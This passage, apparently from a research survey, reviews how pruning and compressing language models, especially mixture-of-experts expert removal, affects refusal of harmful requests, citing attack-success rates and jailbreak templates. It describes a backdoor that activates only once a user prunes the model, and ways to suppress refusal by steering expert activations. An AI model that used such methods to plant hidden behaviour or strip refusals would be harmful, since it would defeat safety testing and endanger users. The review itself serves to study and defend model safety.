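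The best evidence for using a maximum comes from a different kind of compression. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores the stored results that attention reuses from earlier tokens, and discards half of them. The usual score is the average attention each entry received from the last 32 tokens. At the worst moment of a summarisation task, the entries kept by this score held only 33% of the total importance. The paper's method replaces the average with the maximum, and raises any low score to the average of these maxima in case 32 tokens were too few to show that an entry is occasionally needed. These changes raised the worst case to 61%. A maximum is safer here than for activations because an attention weight can't exceed 1, so no entry can dominate as D does.

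The earlier suggestion was to score weights separately on different kinds of request, such as fraud or weapons, and protect those that rank high on any of them. This is a compromise, because it takes the maximum across kinds but averages within each kind to reduce noise. Related methods, known as distributionally robust optimization, minimise the loss on the worst group instead of scoring weights group by group. *DRPruning* (2024) warns that some of them can be overly conservative because they guard against arbitrary groups. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026), which applies the approach to low-bit quantization, notes that the chosen set of distributions determines which changes the objective protects against. For example, minimising the worst-case loss over fraud and weapons requests need not protect against a kind of jailbreak that is in neither group.

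### Choosing what to prune for each prompt

Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, the prompt-by-prompt method from *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* mentioned earlier, builds on Le, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Pruning*, who choose which channels to use while the model runs. The safety version has five stages:

1. **Build a probe.** Select the tokens with the largest internal activations from the incoming prompts.
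2. **Run the probe.** Pass these tokens a few layers ahead through the unpruned model and record how strongly each channel responds.
3. **Compare.** Measure whether the responses are closer to a stored profile of harmful prompts or to one of harmless prompts.
4. **Prune.** Combine the responses with a third profile, from ordinary web text, and remove the channels with the lowest scores. If the prompts look harmful, first reserve places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.
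5. **Answer.** Run the full prompts through the remaining channels.

For the comparison, the method scales the responses and both profiles to add up to 1, and uses KL to measure the distances. If two channels account for 70% and 30% of the response, the distance is 0.03 from a harmful profile of 80% and 20%, and 0.18 from a harmless profile of 40% and 60%. The prompt therefore counts as harmful if the required margin is below 0.15. (The published inequality has the two distances the wrong way round, which would protect harmless prompts, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear.)

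In a layer with 1,000 channels, a pruning ratio of 0.3 leaves 700. When the prompts look harmful, 300 of the 700 are the channels most active on harmful prompts, and the other 400 are chosen by the ordinary score. Many of the 300 would probably have been kept anyway, because a channel that is very active on harmful prompts may be very active on all prompts.

The way Probe Pruning combines the current responses with the stored ones also matters for rare features. If a channel's response is $a$ in the probe and $b$ in the stored profile, the result is

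$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a+b}$$

If a channel's response is 9 on the current prompt and 1 on ordinary text, this gives 8.2, which is close to the maximum of 9 and well above the average of 5. A channel that is rarely active on web text can therefore still score high on a prompt that activates it, even without the safety stage.

The tests used WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. At a ratio of 0.3, Llama 2 7B chat had a refusal rate of 57% with the safety stage, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when channels were removed at random. For the other models, the text gives only relative gains. (It labels the Qwen figures as Llama, evidently by mistake.)

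| Model | Refusal rate compared with Probe Pruning | Refusal rate compared with random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 50% higher | 78% higher |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37% higher | 61% higher |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% higher | 48% higher |

These figures imply that ordinary Probe Pruning kept refusal rates only 18% to 31% higher than random deletion did. That fits the idea that general scores protect refusal poorly, even when the method calculates them on the prompt itself.

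The extra refusals seem to be mostly appropriate. On Llama, agreement with the unpruned model's decisions rose from 62% to 74%. The rate at which the model wrongly complied fell from 31% to 25% in the paper's table, or from 35% to 22% in its text. No experiment reserved 300 channels in some other way, such as by activity on harmless prompts, so it isn't clear how much the harmful profile contributes.

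On Llama, reaching a refusal rate of 50% took 10.3 billion operations per token. The unpruned model needs about 13.5 billion, at two operations per weight, so pruning saved roughly a quarter. In the original method, the probe took about 1.5% of the unpruned model's computation.

When the comparison misses a harmful prompt, the model gets no more protection than plain Probe Pruning provides. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. The stored profiles and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, so the comparison might miss harmful prompts more often when they are disguised in unfamiliar ways. Batching could also hide a harmful prompt, because the method adds up responses across a batch. The tests used batches of 20 prompts, and one harmful prompt among 19 harmless ones might not change the total enough to be detected.

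### Testing the compressed model itself

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that because published importance scores are predictable, an attacker can prepare a model to behave differently once a user prunes it. Safety tests on the original model can't detect this, so the user has to test the pruned model.

Even when nobody has tampered with the model, a reliable score can lead to the wrong choice. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (Zhang, 2026) studied pruning for the group of inputs on which a model does worst. One score gave consistent results on two halves of the data and predicted an improvement of 16.1%, but the models chosen with it were 6.0% to 7.7% worse than two controls.

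The attacks in such a test need to be strong and aimed at the compressed model. *Adversarial Pruning* found that 17 of 26 pruning methods designed for robustness had been tested mainly with a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and that several papers had overestimated their networks' robustness. If a method prunes the model differently for each batch, the test also has to mix harmful and harmless prompts as real traffic does, because the other prompts in a batch affect how the model is pruned.

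## Removing whole experts from mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, anyone can count how often the model uses a given group of weights. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a network called the router scores them for every token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$h(x)=\sum_{j\in T(x)}g_j(x)\,f_j(x)$$

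Here $T(x)$ is the set of selected experts for token $x$, $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$, and $g_j(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

Experts that the router doesn't select for a token still take up memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give the example of Qwen3.5-122B, which runs 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. Experts hold 116 billion of its 122 billion weights, and deleting half of them would cut the model from about 240 GB to 125 GB. If a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router sends it to the remaining expert with the next-highest score, which may not be able to do the same job.

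### Frequency and REAP

The simplest score for expert $j$ is $|\mathcal X_j|$, the number of calibration tokens the router sends to it. An expert selected a hundredth as often as another gets a hundredth of the score. This lowers the score for rare use more than Wanda does, because Wanda's score for a single weight falls only with the square root of how often the weight is used. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of experts, but Tseng and colleagues note that use remains very uneven.

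Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, use the size of an expert's contribution instead. Deleting expert $j$ changes the layer's output by roughly $g_j(x)f_j(x)$, provided its router weight is small. REAP averages the length of this change over only the tokens sent to the expert:

$$S_j=\frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_j}\lVert g_j(x)\,f_j(x)\rVert_2}{|\mathcal X_j|}$$

Suppose expert A handles common words and expert B handles questions about poisons, and each behaves the same way on every token it receives:

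| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens received (frequency score) | 10,000 | 20 |
| Router weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Output size | 5 | 8 |
| Sum of output sizes | 50,000 | 160 |
| REAP score | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Frequency pruning deletes expert B, while REAP deletes expert A. But if the calibration text contains no questions about poisons, B receives no tokens and its REAP score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the software substitutes zero, REAP deletes B first. The REAP score can also be misleading for an expert that receives only a few unrepresentative tokens.

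The table below shows average accuracy on two sets of coding tests after each method removed half the experts. EAN, an earlier score, is the sum of output sizes in the example above.

| Model | Original | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 58.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 59.7% | 32.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66.0% | 1.1% | 60.7% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.9% | 6.2% | 51.3% | 64.6% |

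Frequency alone is a poor guide to which experts to remove. EAN also favours frequently used experts, yet it closes 77% to 94% of the gap between frequency and REAP. Most of REAP's advantage therefore comes from measuring output size, and less of it from removing the penalty on rarely used experts.

Lasby and colleagues tested coding, mathematics, creative writing, tool use and multiple-choice questions, but not refusal. Developers can already apply the method with a standard tool, according to *REAP Expert Pruning*, vLLM's guide to compressing models for its widely used serving program.

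### HOPE: counting interactions between experts

REAP scores each expert alone, although a layer adds up the outputs of several experts at once. HOPE, the method of Tseng and colleagues, also scores pairs:

$$F_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_{ij}}g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert_2$$

$\mathcal X_{ij}$ is the set of tokens for which the router selects both experts, and $N$ is the number of calibration tokens. HOPE looks for the group of experts with the smallest total of $F_{ij}$ over all pairs in the group, including each expert paired with itself.

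For example, three experts might have individual scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two often work together and have a pair score of 1.0, while the other pairs score 0.1. If two experts must be removed, a method that ignores pairs removes the first two, which have a total score of $1.0+1.2+2\times1.0=4.2$. HOPE removes the first and third, which have a lower total of $1.0+1.5+2\times0.1=2.7$.

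In practice, HOPE divides by the number of tokens in $\mathcal X_{ij}$ instead of $N$, so that a pair with a strong but rare joint effect does not score low. Like REAP's average, this helps with rare behaviour, but not when the calibration text never activates the pair. Tseng and colleagues prove that HOPE minimises an upper bound on the error, but their proof covers the version that divides by $N$, not the one they use.

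The comparison covered five methods on three models, with two calibration sets and up to six pruning rates. At rates of 40% to 50%, HOPE had the best average rank (1.58), followed by REAP (2.42). HOPE also beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points on a hard software-engineering test at these rates. The frequency method came last in 43 of the 54 comparisons overall. The tests included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but none measured whether the models refuse harmful requests.

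### How the calibration text changes which experts survive

REAP does not penalise experts for being rarely used, but its results still depend on the calibration text. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, and some pruned models could no longer write coherent text. For the smaller models, they used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, eight times the usual sample for pruning individual weights, so a larger sample of web text did not solve the problem. An expert that matters for code may contribute little on the few web tokens it receives.

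*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports more stability, but under a milder test. Its method scores each expert by multiplying the variation in the expert's output by a term called frequency, which the formula defines as the average router weight over the tokens sent to that expert. The term therefore measures how strongly the router favours an expert once selected, not how often it selects that expert. The method replaces each low-scoring expert with its average output on the calibration text, a fixed vector that the router can still select. In principle, this could preserve the effect of an expert that always pushes the model towards refusal, but only if the calibration text includes requests that activate that expert.

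Zhang and colleagues varied the number of calibration samples from 100 to 1,000 and drew them from either C4 or Zyda-2, another pretraining dataset. Across three models with a quarter of their experts removed, MoNE combined accuracy and stability better than four other pruning methods. Zhang and colleagues also found that largely the same experts scored highly on three ordinary tasks. Neither experiment tested a change as large as going from web pages to refusals, and all nine accuracy tests are standard benchmarks without harmful requests.

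Calibration sets that look very different can lead to very similar pruning. In *Expert Calibration Lens for Pruning Mixture of Experts*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this with sets in different languages. Their tool compares which experts each dataset activates to predict the effect of a new calibration set without pruning the model again. A developer could use it to compare web text with refusals. If both activate the same experts to the same degree, adding refusals to the calibration set would probably have little effect on pruning.

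### A pruning study with a safety score

Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) note in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* that most earlier pruning work has no safety tests. Their own evaluation covers 17 tests in five domains, one of which is safety, bias and ethics.

The pruning method MAESTRO counts how often tokens pass from each expert in one layer to each expert in the next as the model generates text. It treats these counts as a Markov chain, in which the next expert depends only on the current one, and links the last layer back to the first. It then calculates the long-run share of time the chain would spend at each expert and deletes the experts with the smallest shares in each layer.

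This score is close to plain selection frequency. If the router selects $k$ experts per token, each selection of an expert adds $k$ transitions into it and $k$ out of it. The expert's long-run share is then almost exactly its share of selections, apart from small effects at the start and end of each text. MAESTRO therefore penalises rarity about as much as frequency pruning does, except that it counts selections while the model writes its own answers, so its safety results are especially relevant to rarely used experts.

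The table shows scores after each method removed half the experts. Goel and colleagues retrained all the pruned models briefly on 2,000 ordinary conversations.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B: world knowledge | GPT-OSS-20B: safety | Qwen3-30B: world knowledge | Qwen3-30B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6 | 58.2 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| Random | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| REAP | 58.5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
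| MAESTRO | 60.6 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.8 |

Goel and colleagues correctly describe the safety scores as broadly stable, but the scores hardly change with damage of any kind. On GPT-OSS-20B, deleting experts at random gave the highest safety score of any pruning method, although it did the most damage to world knowledge. When they removed a quarter of the experts with MAESTRO, language understanding was 47.9% without retraining and 73.9% with it, but the safety score was almost the same (57.3 without retraining and 58.0 with it).

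The safety tests also don't measure refusal, so a model could stop refusing entirely and keep its score. The tests are TruthfulQA, Winogender (gender bias in interpreting pronouns) and Moral Stories (choices between moral and immoral actions). Goel and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy and recommend targeted safety tests before deployment.

*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (2026) tested the question more directly by compressing Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B in several ways while varying the proportion of safety data. Methods that reduce the number of experts were highly sensitive to that proportion, and HC-SMoE, which merges similar experts into one, was the least stable. Quantization was generally more stable but not harmless. Some heavily pruned models looked steadier on fairness benchmarks even though their answers to the same prompts had drifted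 further from the original model's. These results show that safety data matters when compressing experts, but they do not show that compression removed rarely used ones.

### Running fewer experts per token

A developer can also keep every expert and run fewer of them on each token. This saves time instead of memory, and *SafeStart* measured how it affects refusal in nine models. The main test ran about two thirds of the usual number of experts on 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside two jailbreak templates.

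Removing experts left Qwen1.5-MoE's attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests unchanged at 7.6%, but under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, its ASR rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Its refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 24.0% to 18.8%, so part of the change was a general shift towards compliance. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also became significantly less safe under the same jailbreak, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than two points in all three models. Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer.

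A language model judged the answers, and two people checked 587 of them without knowing which version had produced each one. Counting only clearly harmful answers, they found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE instead of 18.4. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

The remedy is to run all the usual experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, on the original requests and on 889 others not used to design the method.

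| Model | Fewer experts, 472 requests | With the remedy | Fewer experts, 889 requests | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

With eight requests running at once, the remedy kept at least 85% of the speedup. It works less well when the jailbreak moves the decision to refuse past the opening of the answer. Under a template that dictates the answer's first words, Ling-lite's attack success rate rose by 12.5 points with the remedy and by 6.8 without it. The remedy also doesn't help after permanent pruning, because the full set of experts no longer exists.

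These results are limited evidence about rarely used experts. For each token, the method drops the selected experts with the lowest router scores, which may be experts that the model uses constantly. In the three affected models, dropping an expert also weakens the combined output, because the router doesn't rescale the remaining weights. Keeping every expert but weakening their output by the same amount raised the ASR in all three models. Removing experts but restoring the strength of the output raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two, the weaker output seems to matter more than the absence of particular experts.

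### Shared and routed experts

Expert pruning normally removes only routed experts, so refusal should survive pruning better if it depends mainly on shared experts. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) examined both types of expert in four models, identifying neurons whose activation differed unusually strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons were somewhat less common in shared experts, where their share was 0.63 to 0.89 times that in routed experts, depending on the model.

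They then deleted such neurons in each kind of expert and measured compliance with harmful requests. They also trained small additions to the shared experts to prefer safe answers, using the same preference loss as Q-resafe, and repeated the deletions. The table shows the ASR for the most damaging of four ways of choosing the neurons.

| Model | Original, intact | Original, shared neurons deleted | Original, routed neurons deleted | Trained, intact | Trained, routed neurons deleted |
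|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 32.4% | 39.4% | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 61.3% | 60.3% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 2.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 13.2% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that the balance between shared and routed experts differs between models, and that most of Qwen3.5's safety is in its routed experts. The deletions in the original models don't show this difference clearly. In the first three models, deleting routed neurons did more harm than deleting shared ones, and in Qwen3.5 neither had much effect. Routed experts also contain far more neurons, so deleting a similar share of them removes much more of the model.

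The argument for Qwen3.5 relies mainly on the effects of the training. This training made the intact model safer, but after routed neurons were deleted, the trained model complied more than twice as often as the untrained one. Qwen3.5's shared expert has only 512 neurons per layer, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5-MoE's, and may be too small to make up for losses elsewhere.

In the other three models, training the shared experts gave considerable protection even when only neurons in routed experts were deleted. A developer could try this before pruning experts, but Meng and colleagues didn't test the deletion of whole experts or measure over-refusal.

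### Whether rarely chosen experts carry refusal

There is good evidence that some experts matter much more for safety than others. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes a method called SteerMoE that finds such experts by comparing how often they activate on paired safe and unsafe inputs. Switching some of them on or off can make a model much safer or much less safe. But nobody appears to have shown that refusal depends on experts that seldom activate on ordinary text.

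An expert can be used much more for one kind of input than for another and still be used often in both. If the router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, the average expert receives about 3% of tokens. An expert that receives 30% of tokens in one kind of input and 10% in the other would stand out when the two are compared, but it would also be used well above the average rate.

How often the router selects an expert may also be a poor measure of its role in refusal. Marbut and Wheeler (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suppressed refusal in three models by changing their internal activations. Changing the output of a single expert achieved on average 78% of the full effect at the best location for it, and 54% at the location that worked best for the whole layer. The refusal signals they found this way differed from those in the router's choices. They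 conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the model and has no single mechanism.

A direct test would be easier for whole experts than for single weights, because Qwen3.5-122B has only 12,288 routed experts. Researchers could count how often web text activates each expert, delete the least used ones in small groups, and measure refusal of harmful and harmless requests after each deletion. Deleting groups of frequently used experts of the same size would show whether the rarely used ones matter more for refusal than for other abilities.
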